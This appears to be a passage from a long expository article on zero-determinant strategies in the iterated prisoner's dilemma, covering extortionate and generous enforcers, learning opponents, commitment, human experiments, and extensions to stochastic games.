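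Many partner strategies don't enforce a linear relation between the players' payoffs. A player using *grim trigger*, (1, 0, 0, 0), cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. Hilbe and colleagues show that if grim trigger isn't a partner strategy in a given game, no other memory-one strategy is. With the usual payoffs, this means that partner strategies exist only if the discount factor is above ½. But grim trigger is poor at steering an opponent that is still learning. After a single defection, the opponent can't get more than 1 in any later round, and it gets 0 if it cooperates. With a generous enforcer, it can gradually get back to 3 by cooperating.

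Hilbe and colleagues contrast partners with *competitive strategies*, under which a player never gets less than its opponent. Without discounting, a memory-one strategy is competitive if the player never cooperates after mutual defection and p₂ + p₃ is at most 1. Extortionate strategies and always defecting are both competitive. Under a generous strategy, the enforcer never gets more than its opponent.

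Tit-for-tat is both a partner strategy and a competitive strategy only when there is no discounting. With discounting, the first round affects the players' overall payoffs. A partner then has to open with cooperation, while a competitive player has to open with defection to avoid falling behind an opponent that always defects.

A tournament shows how different winning matches is from scoring well. In 2012, the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran one modelled on Axelrod's and entered an extortionate strategy with s = ½. According to Shulman, it came second in matches won and second to last in total points. Always defecting came first in matches won and last in points. Stewart and Plotkin also entered a generous strategy with the same slope, which won the tournament on points, about one percentage point ahead of a more familiar forgiving version of tit-for-tat. That margin is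 tiny, and the ranking depends on which strategies take part. The result still fits the payoffs in the table, since an extortionate player outscores its opponents but does well only against those that keep cooperating.

### What the enforcer gives up

Against an opponent that always cooperates, a fair or generous enforcer earns 2 points per round less than it would by always defecting. The difference is 1.27 points for the extortionate strategy in the table and 1.33 for the equalizer.

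That comparison is right only if the opponent would keep cooperating. An opponent that cooperates because of the enforcer's strategy would stop if the enforcer always defected, and both would then get 1 per round. Against such an opponent, the generous enforcer should be compared with a stricter zero-determinant strategy. An extortionate enforcer with a slope of 0.1 gets 4.13 from a fully cooperative opponent and leaves it 1.31, which is still more than the opponent would get by defecting. A generous enforcer gets 1.13 less per round than the extortionate one, and it also bears most of the loss if the opponent never starts cooperating.

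An enforcer that cares only about its own payoff and is sure that the opponent will adapt should therefore choose extortion. An enforcer might instead offer fair or generous terms because, for example, its designer wants a high total payoff or it doubts that the opponent will accept a small share.

### Customers and other third parties

A strategy that is fair between the players may still harm people outside the game. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose, 2025) studies a market in which a few firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm is tempted to produce more than is best for the firms as a group. "Cooperation" here means holding back output to keep the price up, which economists call collusion.

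Ueda and colleagues prove that a firm can enforce a linear relation between its own profit and its rivals' average profit. However, it cannot enforce some relations if firms can overproduce until they sell at a loss. A rival can then always earn zero by producing nothing, or lose money by flooding the market, so no equalizer can fix the rival's profit at one value. Extortion fails for a similar reason, because when a rival floods the market, the enforcer would have to lose several times as much as the rival, which it can't do with the same production capacity.

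In numerical tests, Ueda and colleagues found that a zero-determinant strategy could promote collusion in a market with two firms, but not in one with three. They conclude that such strategies can promote cooperation between firms.

We can work out what full collusion would mean for customers in a simple case where two firms have no costs and the price equals 1 minus their total output. *Consumer surplus* is what customers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

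| | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round Nash equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Full collusion | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

By colluding, the two firms together gain 0.028 and their customers lose 0.097, three and a half times as much.

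## Opponents that learn, resist or bargain

An enforced linear relation between the two players' payoffs holds against every opponent, but both payoffs rise only if the opponent switches to a strategy that puts them higher on that line. Whether it does depends on how it chooses its strategy and on whether it thinks the enforcer might change its own.

### Opponents with a fixed strategy

An opponent that never changes its strategy doesn't respond to incentives. Suppose it plays tit-for-tat. Against the generous enforcer from the last section, (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2), both players end up cooperating permanently and get 3 each. Against the extortionate enforcer, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), both end up defecting permanently and get 1 each. Tit-for-tat is itself a zero-determinant strategy, so each player restricts the payoffs to a line, and the payoffs must settle where the two lines cross.

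Shulman compares tit-for-tat's behaviour in the second match to rejecting an unfair offer, although tit-for-tat is only copying its opponent's moves. If the extortioner switched to a fairer strategy, tit-for-tat would go back to cooperating.

Win-stay, lose-shift also scores 3 against the generous enforcer. Against the extortionate enforcer, it scores 1.45 and the enforcer scores 2.36. The enforcer can raise or lower its own score by choosing a different line, but this doesn't steer its opponent.

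### Opponents that improve in small steps

Press and Dyson considered an opponent that makes small changes to its four probabilities of cooperating, always in a direction that raises its own payoff. In their simulations, the enforcer used an extortion factor of 5, and the payoffs rose to the maximum of 3.94 for the enforcer and 1.59 for the opponent in all ten runs they plotted. They had no proof that this always happens, and the opponent could in principle stop at a *local peak*, where no small change helps but a large one would.

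In *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Chen and Zinger (2014) define an *adapting path* as a smooth path through the memory-one strategies along which the opponent's payoff keeps rising. The path ends only where the opponent can no longer extend it, and the opponent mustn't slow down so much that it never arrives. They proved that against any zero-determinant strategy with a positive slope, whether fair, generous or extortionate, every adapting path ends at the top of the payoff line the strategy enforces, wherever the opponent starts and whichever improving direction it takes.

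The theorem requires both payoff conditions from the last section. The payoffs for exploiting and being exploited must sum to more than twice the mutual-defection payoff and less than twice the mutual-cooperation payoff. If the lower bound fails, permanent defection becomes a local maximum of the learner's payoff against fair and extortionate enforcers, so a learner that starts by always defecting and adjusts its strategy in small steps will keep defecting.

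In their proof, Chen and Zinger examine how the payoffs change when the opponent raises one of its four probabilities of cooperating. Because the line slopes upward, both payoffs change in the same direction. The rate of change is a positive number times two factors, each of which is linear in each of the opponent's other three probabilities. Such a function takes its extreme values at the corners of the cube, where every probability is 0 or 1, so they only have to check eight corners. The product of the factors is never negative, so more cooperation after any outcome never lowers the opponent's payoff, and that payoff cannot have a local peak below the top of the line.

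The opponent need not learn to cooperate unconditionally. Against a fair or generous enforcer, it only has to cooperate after every round of mutual cooperation. Against an extortionate enforcer, it must also cooperate after every round in which the enforcer exploits it. Its probabilities of cooperating after other outcomes stop mattering, because those outcomes no longer occur. With a negative slope, the opponent generally has an incentive to defect and learns to do so.

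This result is notable because cooperating more doesn't always raise a player's payoff against other strategies. In an example from Chen and Zinger, a player uses (0.9, 0, 1, 1) against an opponent using (1, 0, 1, 1). The two soon fall into taking turns exploiting each other, which gives them 2.5 each with the usual payoffs. If the opponent instead defects again a tenth of the time after exploiting the player, the pair sometimes reaches mutual defection, from which both return to cooperation. Each then gets 2.61, so both do better when the opponent is less cooperative.

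Even when full cooperation is the opponent's only best response to a strategy, a learning opponent can still get stuck at a local peak. Hao, Li and Zhou (2018), in *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call such a strategy "cooperation-enforcing". Grim trigger, which defects forever after the opponent's first defection, meets their conditions. An opponent that cooperates 99% of the time after mutual cooperation will eventually trigger this punishment. Raising the 99% to 99.9% doesn't change the opponent's long-run payoff, but defecting more often after that first defection improves it. An opponent that learns by making small changes to its strategy therefore ends up defecting.

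*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extended the theorem to discounted games under the same payoff condition. The opening move matters in these games, and the opponent may at first gain by opening with defection more often, but it still ends up cooperating from the first round on. In simulations of the learning, with payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, opponents reached full cooperation from all the random starting strategies tested, but the guarantee of reaching it gives little indication of how long it will take. One run with δ = 0.99 took 247 updates. Another, with a different enforcer and δ = 0.34, just above the lowest value at which such strategies exist in that game, took 9,841.

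The theorem also assumes that the opponent can tell which small changes raise its long-run payoff. A real learner has to estimate this from a limited number of rounds. Policy-gradient learners, which adjust their probabilities using such estimates, can get stuck. Even so, extortion works best against learners. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), agents trained to influence their opponents' learning discovered extortionate strategies on their own.

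### Opponents that refuse

Press and Dyson contrast such learners with an opponent that has a *theory of mind*, meaning only that it believes the enforcer has its own strategy and can change it. Such an opponent has a reason to refuse the extortioner's terms, which makes the game resemble an ultimatum game.

With an extortion factor of 3, accepting extortion gives the opponent 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73, while constant defection gives both 1 and fair terms would give both 3. With δ = 0.99, an opponent that is sure of eventually getting fair terms does better by refusing for up to 78 rounds than by accepting, ignoring the few rounds needed to switch. An extortioner that is equally sure of winning does better by holding out for only up to 30 rounds than by offering fair terms at once. It loses 2 points per round of deadlock relative to a fair deal, and would gain only 0.73 per round by winning.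 If each waits for the other to give in, the opponent therefore has the stronger position, even though the extortioner's strategy controls the relation between their payoffs.

The opponent's bargaining power depends on the extortioner paying attention. Press and Dyson advise an extortioner facing a simple learner to fix its strategy and stop monitoring the game. If the extortioner suspects that its opponent has a theory of mind, they advise it to keep watching for signs of refusal and perhaps lower its extortion factor, even as far as 1. If the extortioner has stopped monitoring, an opponent that holds out lowers both players' payoffs without winning better terms.

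Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski found in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014) that people often refuse to cooperate fully with an extortioner. They have less reason to refuse a generous player. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* points out that full cooperation with a generous player is both the most profitable response and the fairest, whereas the most profitable response to an extortioner makes the payoffs most unequal.

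### Unbending strategies

An opponent can resist extortion without always defecting. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reverse the usual roles by fixing the opponent's strategy and letting the extortioner adjust. They call the opponent's strategy *unbending* if it meets two conditions. First, the payoffs must not depend on φ, the strength of the extortioner's correction, so that the extortioner can't gain by tuning it. Second, the extortioner's payoff must fall whenever it raises its extortion factor. An extortioner that wants a higher payoff then has to lower the factor towards 1, where its strategy becomes fair.

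Generous strategies are unbending. Take one with s = ½ and l = 3, such as the worked strategy. An extortioner with factor χ holds the payoffs to a line through (1, 1), and the generous player holds them to a line through (3, 3). Solving the two equations gives

extortioner's payoff = (4χ − 1) / (2χ − 1)

| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner's payoff against the generous player | Generous player's payoff | Extortioner's payoff against a player that always cooperates |
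|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 3.31 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.11 | 4.13 |

When the extortioner demands more, the slope of its line changes, and the point where the two lines cross moves down the generous player's line. Because that line slopes upward, both players' payoffs fall. A player that always cooperates has no upward-sloping line, so the extortioner gains each time it demands more.

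Refusing to give in to an extortioner is risky for a generous player, because it benefits only if the extortioner adjusts. If the extortioner doesn't, then at an extortion factor of 3 the generous player gets 1.40, which is less than the extortioner gets and less than the 1.91 it would get by giving in.

Chen and Fu show that the same holds for all zero-determinant strategies with a slope between 0 and 1 and a baseline above the mutual-defection payoff. Another class consists of strategies that always cooperate after mutual cooperation and never cooperate after exploiting the other player, with limits on how often they cooperate after being exploited or after mutual defection. One member is (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), which earlier researchers found by computer search. An extortioner with an extortion factor of 2 gets a payoff of 2 against this strategy, while a fair player would get 3.

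Tit-for-tat is a borderline case. It holds an extortioner to a payoff of 1 whether the extortion factor is 10 or 1.01, and only an exactly fair player can get 3. This punishes extortion harshly, but an extortioner that gradually lowers its factor gains nothing until the factor reaches 1, whereas a generous player rewards each small reduction.

Win-stay, lose-shift isn't unbending with the usual payoffs. An extortioner's payoff against it rises with the extortion factor, from 2 when the factor is close to 1 towards 2.67. The payoff instead falls as the factor rises in games where the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited add up to less than twice the mutual-defection payoff. In Chen and Fu's example, the payoffs are 2 for exploiting, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −3 for being exploited. An extortioner with a factor of 2 then gets −0.45, while win-stay, lose-shift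 gets −0.23. The extortioner still enforces its relation, but when both players score below the mutual-defection payoff, that relation makes its loss twice its opponent's.

Most of this work concerns players that choose only how much to extort. In a companion paper, *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), Chen and Fu let the learning player choose any probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates, and any probability after it defects. They use a *donation game*, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Unbending zero-determinant strategies always lead the learning player to cooperate, as expected from Chen and Zinger's theorem.

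The other class is less reliable. If b/c is at least 1.618, the golden ratio, the learner earns the most by always returning cooperation, but it may not learn to do so. With b = 4 and c = 1, for example, the strategy (1, 0.75, 0, 0.31) gives the learner a payoff of 3 for always returning cooperation and 2.22 for always defecting. But a learner that never cooperates after a defection, and returns cooperation less than one time in seven, gains by returning even less, so it drifts towards always defecting.

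These results make generous strategies more attractive for steering. An enforcer that uses one can lead a small-step learner to full cooperation and gives an extortionate opponent a reason to become fair. Both results require the enforcer to keep its strategy fixed while the other player adjusts. When Chen and Fu let both players adjust, the result was closer to an arms race, although the unbending player could still secure fairness if it remained partly unbending.

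### When two extortioners meet

Suppose both players extort, with factors χ and χ′. The first player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 must be χ times the second's, and the second's must be χ′ times the first's. If either factor is above 1, both gains must be zero, so each player gets 1. Sigmund and Nowak gave an example in the online discussion of Press and Dyson's paper, in which two players each guarantee themselves twice the other's gain and neither gains anything.

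An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so two extortioners who reach that state stay there. If two copies of the extortionate strategy with a factor of 3 start out cooperating, they reach mutual defection after about seven rounds on average.

The next table gives a player's long-run payoff for three possible commitments, depending on what the other player has committed to.

| Player's strategy | Other player extorts (factor 3) | Other player is generous (s = ½) | Other player always cooperates |
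|---|---|---|---|
| Extort (factor 3) | 1.00 | 2.20 | 3.73 |
| Generous (s = ½) | 1.40 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

If these were the only options, two generous players would be in equilibrium, and so would an extortioner and a player that always cooperates. A player that can credibly commit first can choose the equilibrium it prefers. If both commit to extortion without knowing the other's choice, each gets a payoff of 1.

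### Commitment

Press and Dyson's advice to watch for refusal and lower the extortion factor conflicts with their theorem, which assumes the enforcer never changes its strategy. A commenter, Kindly, made this objection under teageegeepea's *"Extortionate" strategy beats tit-for-tat in iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong. A player that drops its zero-determinant strategy after 100 disappointing moves is using a different strategy, one with a 100-move memory. The argument for giving in to extortion requires the extortioner's strategy to be fixed, so the extortioner cannot bargain.

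The objection seems right, and it matters in practice. Suppose the enforcer extorts with a factor of 3 but will switch to fair play if the opponent is still defecting after 100 rounds, and the opponent knows this. With δ = 0.99, the opponent gets 1.91 by giving in at once and 1.73 by refusing. With δ = 0.999, it does better by refusing, which gets it 2.81. Cooperating more during those 100 rounds would still raise both players' payoffs, but the opponent would lose the better terms later, so it now has an incentive to keep defecting.

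The same problem affects a more hopeful proposal from the online discussion, where Press describes an agreement to set each other's payoff to 3 as an "enforceable treaty". If one player lets the other's payoff drop, the other lowers the first player's payoff by the same amount for the same length of time, and both have time to negotiate. But each player has to revise its equalizer in response to events, which makes the treaty a longer-memory strategy. The theorem about a fixed equalizer doesn't prove that this strategy is stable, so it needs its own proof.

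One reply is that a program can commit to a strategy in a way that a person can't. A person who sees that extortion is failing will be tempted to change course, while a program can keep applying the same four probabilities indefinitely. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) starts from a security game in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker chooses a best response. There is also some evidence that commitment affects human opponents, since Chen and Fu cite experiments in which players who had resisted extortion could give up once they knew they were facing preprogrammed computer agents.

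The information an opponent needs depends on how it makes decisions. An opponent that learns in small steps only needs to know how changes to its own strategy affect its payoff. It doesn't need to know that there is an enforcer, so the enforcer's commitment works even if it is secret.

An opponent that calculates a best response needs to know the enforcer's probabilities. It can estimate them from past play, but slowly. After seeing the enforcer's reply to the same outcome 100 times, its estimate of a probability near ½ could still easily be off by 0.1, and to learn about every outcome it has to make some moves that lower its own payoff. Showing it the probabilities directly may help. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* reports an experiment in which one player in an asymmetric social dilemma chose a probability of cooperating. Extortionate players who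 cooperated often enough got more cooperation when the other player could see this probability than when they could see only the resulting moves.

An opponent that might bargain needs to know whether the enforcer will keep its strategy, which no record of past play can show. Access to the enforcer's code would show that the program never revises its strategy, but not that the operator can't replace the program. An opponent that expects a replacement can try to bargain with the operator by refusing to cooperate. A credible commitment therefore has to bind whoever controls the program.

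Fair and generous enforcers need this kind of credibility less than extortioners do, because an opponent already gets a payoff of 3 by cooperating and has little to gain by holding out. The main risk for the opponent is that the enforcer will start exploiting it once it cooperates reliably.

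## Experiments with human players

People don't fit neatly into either of Press and Dyson's categories, because they may both learn from their payoffs and refuse terms that seem unfair. The most direct experiments pair volunteers with computer programs that play a fixed zero-determinant strategy, so the experimenters know exactly how much each volunteer could gain by cooperating.

### Sixty rounds against an unknown opponent

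Hilbe and colleagues published the first of these experiments in 2014. They recruited 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg, who each played 60 rounds for money. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents, so each point in the usual table was worth 10 cents. The students knew that they would play many rounds, but not how many, or whether their opponent was a person. Each played against one of four programs.

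| Program | Slope | Students | Program's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | ⅓ | 16 | 19.2 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | ⅔ | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | ⅔ | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | ⅓ | 16 | 23.7 cents |

The strongly extortionate program used (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0) and opened with defection. The strongly generous one used (1, 0.182, 1, 0.364) and opened with cooperation. All four slopes are positive, so always cooperating earned human players the most.

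The extortionate programs beat their human opponents, but the generous programs earned about 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs and in 68% with the generous ones. With the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs, the rise from 30% to 40% was not statistically significant. By then, a third of the students facing extortion refused to cooperate, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity.

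Withholding cooperation from the extortionate program cost the students money. Including a €10 fee for turning up, they earned €17.65 on average against the strongly extortionate program and €26.78 against the strongly generous one. Without the fee, that was about 12.8 and 28 cents per round. A student who always cooperated with the strong extortioner could have expected about 19 cents per round, or nearly €4 more over the whole game than students earned against it on average. Hilbe and colleagues estimate that cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a student 1.1 cents per round and the extortioner 2.9 cents. They therefore describe withholding cooperation as costly punishment.

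It is less clear that the students meant to punish anyone. Hilbe and colleagues favour an explanation based on fairness, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. The researchers doubt that the students ran out of time to learn, because the two kinds of program were equally complex and the rewards for cooperating with them were similar. Switching from constant defection to constant cooperation would gain a student slightly more with the strong extortioner (9.1 cents per round) than with the strongly generous program (7.7 cents).

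But that reward was harder to discover with the extortioner. After mutual defection, a student has to restart cooperation alone and earns nothing in that round. The extortioner then cooperates only 54% of the time in the next round. The strongly generous program restarts cooperation by itself after 36% of mutual defections.

Ordinary reciprocity could also produce much of the gap. Across the experiment, students cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. If every student had simply followed those two probabilities, without learning or comparing payoffs, they would have cooperated in about 37% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 63% with the generous ones. That 26-point gap is three quarters of the observed one. The low cooperation rate alone therefore doesn't show that students noticed the unequal totals and objected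 to them.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalysed the data to test the fairness explanation. In the two strong treatments, students initially cooperated about 31% of the time. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program and 33% with the extortionate one. Simulated learners that optimised only their own payoff learned to cooperate with both programs. Learners that optimised for equality and the total payoff didn't fully cooperate with the extortioner, which matches the students better. However, the simulated learners could detect whether each small change in strategy would raise their payoff, while the students had to work this out from 60 noisy rounds.

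### Five hundred rounds against a known computer

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested two possible explanations for these results: the short game and the students' uncertainty about their opponent. They recruited 256 students at Zhejiang University in China and assigned 32 to each of eight treatments. The treatments differed in whether the game lasted at least 60 or at least 500 rounds, whether the program was extortionate or generous, and whether the instructions described the opponent as "a fixed computer program" or just as a fixed opponent.

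| | Hilbe and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 students in Germany | 256 students in China |
| Rounds | 60 | 60 or 500, then a 10% chance of ending after each further round |
| Knowledge of the opponent | Not told whether it was a person or a computer | Half knew that it was a computer program |
| Programs | Strong and mild | The same strong programs only |

The extortionate program did better only when the game was long and the participants knew that they faced a computer.

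| Rounds | Participants knew it was a program | Program with the higher score | Cooperation with the extortioner over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate | Rose |
| 500 | No | Generous | Fell |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 60 | No | Generous | No clear trend |

In the long games where participants knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the 3 points available from mutual cooperation. Participants cooperated at similar rates with both, 68% with the extortionate program and 65% with the generous one. Between the first and last hundred rounds, cooperation rose from 56% to 76% with the extortionate program and from 51% to 72% with the generous one.

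Wang and colleagues varied the length of the game and players' knowledge of the opponent separately, and found that neither was enough alone. The strategies' parameters can't explain the disagreement with the 2014 study, because the strong programs were identical. National differences also seem unlikely to explain it, since the short games without information about the opponent reproduced the German result.

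The fall in cooperation in the long games against an unidentified extortioner is probably the best evidence that beliefs about the opponent matter. If people had only needed more time to discover the reward for cooperating, 500 rounds should have helped these players too. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper on the long games against a known computer, reports that participants still cooperated 61% of the time after the extortioner had defected, compared with 22% across the 2014 experiment. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning* cites the Chinese experiment as evidence that the gap in cooperation disappears when people know that they face a computer, but the gap disappeared only in the long games.

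Participants told that they are playing "a fixed computer program" also learn that no person is profiting from their cooperation, which might make unequal payoffs less annoying, and that the opponent won't change its strategy, which removes the bargaining reason for refusing to cooperate. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two pieces of information. Wang and colleagues ask whether people would respond in the same way to a human who used a fixed strategy.

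"Outperform" refers only to the program's own score. In the long games where participants knew they were playing a computer, Xu and colleagues report that participants averaged 1.70 points per round against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program. With the programs' scores added, the totals were 4.65 under extortion and 5.01 under generosity. An operator that wanted a high total payoff would therefore have chosen the generous program, even in the one setting where extortion earned its user more.

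### The power to replace a partner

In these experiments, participants could refuse to cooperate but couldn't be replaced. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave one player the power to exclude others. Their 167 students played only with each other, for the same payoffs in cents. In each of 60 rounds, a "double player" played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two "single players". In 29 of the 46 groups, a third single player waited without earning anything, and every ten rounds the double player could swap this person for one of the active two. All participants knew these rules.

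Without replacement, double players averaged 20.7 cents per game and single players 18.8. With replacement, they averaged 24.3 and 19.4. Single players also cooperated more when they could be replaced, in 55% of rounds instead of 42%. They had good reason to, because a single player who had cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer had a 51% chance of being replaced, compared with 17% for one who had cooperated more.

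Hilbe and colleagues classified a double player as an extortioner if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners and if the least cooperative partner earned less than the most cooperative one. By this definition, 13 of the 29 double players with the power to replace were extortioners, compared with one of the 17 without it. The 13 extortioners with this power earned 27.1 cents per game, while their partners earned 16.1. In the other 16 groups with replacement, both sides averaged 22.1 cents. Extortion therefore changed how the payoffs were divided much more than it changed their total.

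This comparison probably overstates what a player gains by choosing extortion, since the double players chose their own behaviour and some may have become extortioners because their partners were compliant. The extortioners also don't seem to have relied on conditional cooperation alone. On average they cooperated 43% of the time after a partner cooperated and 21% after a partner defected. Against a player who always used those probabilities, a partner would earn about 18 cents per round by always defecting and only 13 by always cooperating. The threat of replacement presumably supplied much of the missing incentive to cooperate.

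Refusal can also be too expensive when a whole group depends on cooperation. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) studied 630 students in a game modelled on climate negotiations. Each student had €40 and could contribute up to €4 in each of ten rounds. If a group contributed less than half of its money, its members had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Each group played three games. Among the 15 groups of six, the more generous members made up for the selfish members' shortfall in 9 groups in the first game and 13 in the third. Among the 15 groups of 18, they did so in only 5 groups in the first game and 7 in the third.

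Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners because they consistently contributed less than their share and often got others to compensate. This is a looser test than checking for a linear relation between payoffs. The researchers suggest that people tolerated extortion more than in the prisoner's dilemma because resisting it endangered everything they had left.

Making their terms visible also helped extortioners in the experiment from *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, in which 112 students at the University of Trento played at least 20 rounds with a new partner each round. Only one of the two roles could profit by defecting against a cooperator. In that role, 10 of 29 players averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff when partners could see how often they had cooperated so far, compared with none of 27 when partners could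 see only their last move. Because partners changed every round, the experiment tests reputation more than one player's control over another, but it shows that people will knowingly accept an unequal deal.

### A bonus for finishing ahead

Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, tested whether people would keep extorting if they had a separate reason to beat their partner. They paired 102 students in Kiel for 49 rounds with the same payoffs in cents. Fifteen pairs had no prize for finishing ahead. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could win €10 by earning at least 10% more than their partner, and both players knew who it was. In the other 18 pairs, either player could win it.

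| Treatment | Cooperation | Mutual defection | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 55% | 24% of rounds | 23.1 cents |
| One player can win the bonus | 35% | 46% | 18.9 cents |
| Either player can win the bonus | 35% | 45% | 19.0 cents |

At 19 cents per round, a player earned about €9.30 from the game itself, so winning the bonus more than doubled their income. When only one player could win the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible players won it.

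Becks and Milinski identified 19 players in the bonus treatments whose behaviour resembled extortion. Their partners often defected, so the extortioners earned less than generous-looking players in the pairs without a bonus. Extortion paid off only when the €10 bonus was included. But the extortioners did not give in, and were no more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. When only one player could win the bonus, they became less likely to return cooperation.

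Becks and Milinski say this was not extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense. They also selected players for this analysis partly by their results, including the 10% lead that won the bonus, so the unequal payoffs are expected. The drop in cooperation doesn't depend on that classification, because it was measured by comparing whole treatments. A partner's refusal can make an extortioner relent only if the extortioner cares enough about the payoffs the partner controls, and here the bonus, which came from outside the game, outweighed them.

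### Fair programs and the "bot" label

The closest recent test of a strategy that enforces a fair relation between payoffs used *tit-for-tat*. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) report two experiments with 4,171 American adults, who first played ten rounds against a program. The instructions described the program as either a bot or another person. In the first experiment, with 2,053 participants, players' odds of cooperating were about 2.5 times as high with a tit-for-tat partner as with one that moved at random, and the gap widened over the ten rounds.

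This doesn't show that the incentive caused the cooperation. A partner that always cooperated raised the odds of cooperation by almost as much, a factor of 2.3, although participants could have exploited it freely. Tit-for-tat also cooperates until the participant defects, so many participants may never have seen a difference between the two.

Calling the partner a bot cut the odds of cooperation by about two thirds, whereas in Wang and colleagues' study, knowing about the computer helped the extortionate program. Both findings would make sense if people feel less obliged to be kind to a machine and also less offended when it takes more than its share. When participants then played a real human partner, those who had played tit-for-tat cooperated more than those who had faced a random player, and those who thought they had played a bot cooperated less.

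Generous strategies have steered people more dependably than extortionate ones. Cooperation rose over time with the generous programs in the 2014 experiment and in all four of Wang and colleagues' generous treatments, regardless of game length or what participants knew. With extortionate programs, it rose significantly only in long games where participants knew they were playing a computer. The rewards for cooperating were similar, so a positive slope is not enough to predict how people will respond. Many people do follow the incentive, but when they may be dealing with another person, an enforcer that imposes an unequal split can lose more from reduced cooperation than it gains from its larger share.

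## An algorithm that learns to align an opponent's incentives

The programs in these experiments used probabilities that researchers had calculated from a small, fixed payoff table. Software agents often have no such table, and their payoffs can change with the situation. McAvoy and colleagues extended the theory to games that change over time and trained an enforcer to find its strategy through practice.

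### Games that change over time

In a *stochastic game*, the payoffs depend on a *state* as well as on the players' actions. In each round, the players observe the state, act and collect their payoffs. The game then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the players' actions. For example, if two fishing crews share a lake, the state might be the number of fish left, and a large catch this year would lower what both crews can earn next year. A repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

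A memory-one strategy here sets the probability of each action based on the current state, the previous state and both players' previous actions, which is more information than it uses in a repeated game.

One of the test games is a simplified coin game between a blue player and a red player. One coin appears each round, alternating between blue and red. Whoever takes the coin gets 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players go for the same coin, each has a 50% chance of getting it. Cooperating means taking only coins of one's own colour, and defecting means going for every coin.

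Both players always go for their own colour, so only one player's choice matters in each round. If red leaves a blue coin alone, blue gets 1 and red gets 0. If red goes for it, blue gets −0.5 on average and red gets 0.5. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only on average over rounds. Averaged over one coin of each colour, each player gets 0.5 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.75 and the other player gets −0.25.

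### A condition on neighbouring rounds

In the one-state game, the enforcer's probability of cooperating also serves as a record of past imbalances, and the enforcer can start to correct each imbalance in the next round. With several states, the enforcer may not have a chance to do that so soon. McAvoy and colleagues therefore keep the record in a separate function, ψ (psi), which assigns a number to each combination of a state and an action by the enforcer.

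Let σ be the current state, x the enforcer's action and y the opponent's. The imbalance is again the gap between what the relation prescribes for the opponent in this round and what the opponent gets. If a function ψ exists such that

imbalance(σ, x, y) = ψ(σ, x) − δ × E[ψ(σ′, x′)] − (1 − δ) × E[ψ(σ₀, x₀)]

for every state and every pair of actions, then the enforcer's strategy holds the long-run payoffs to the relation, whatever strategy the opponent uses and however much it remembers. E stands for an expected value, σ′ and x′ are the state and the enforcer's action in the next round, and σ₀ and x₀ are those in the opening round.

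To see why this works, suppose a new game starts whenever one ends. The next round belongs to the same game with probability δ and opens a new game with probability 1 − δ, so the last two terms add up to the expected value of ψ in the next round. The condition requires each round's imbalance to equal the expected fall in ψ from that round to the next. Since ψ stays within fixed limits, its rises and falls cancel in the long run, so the average imbalance is zero.

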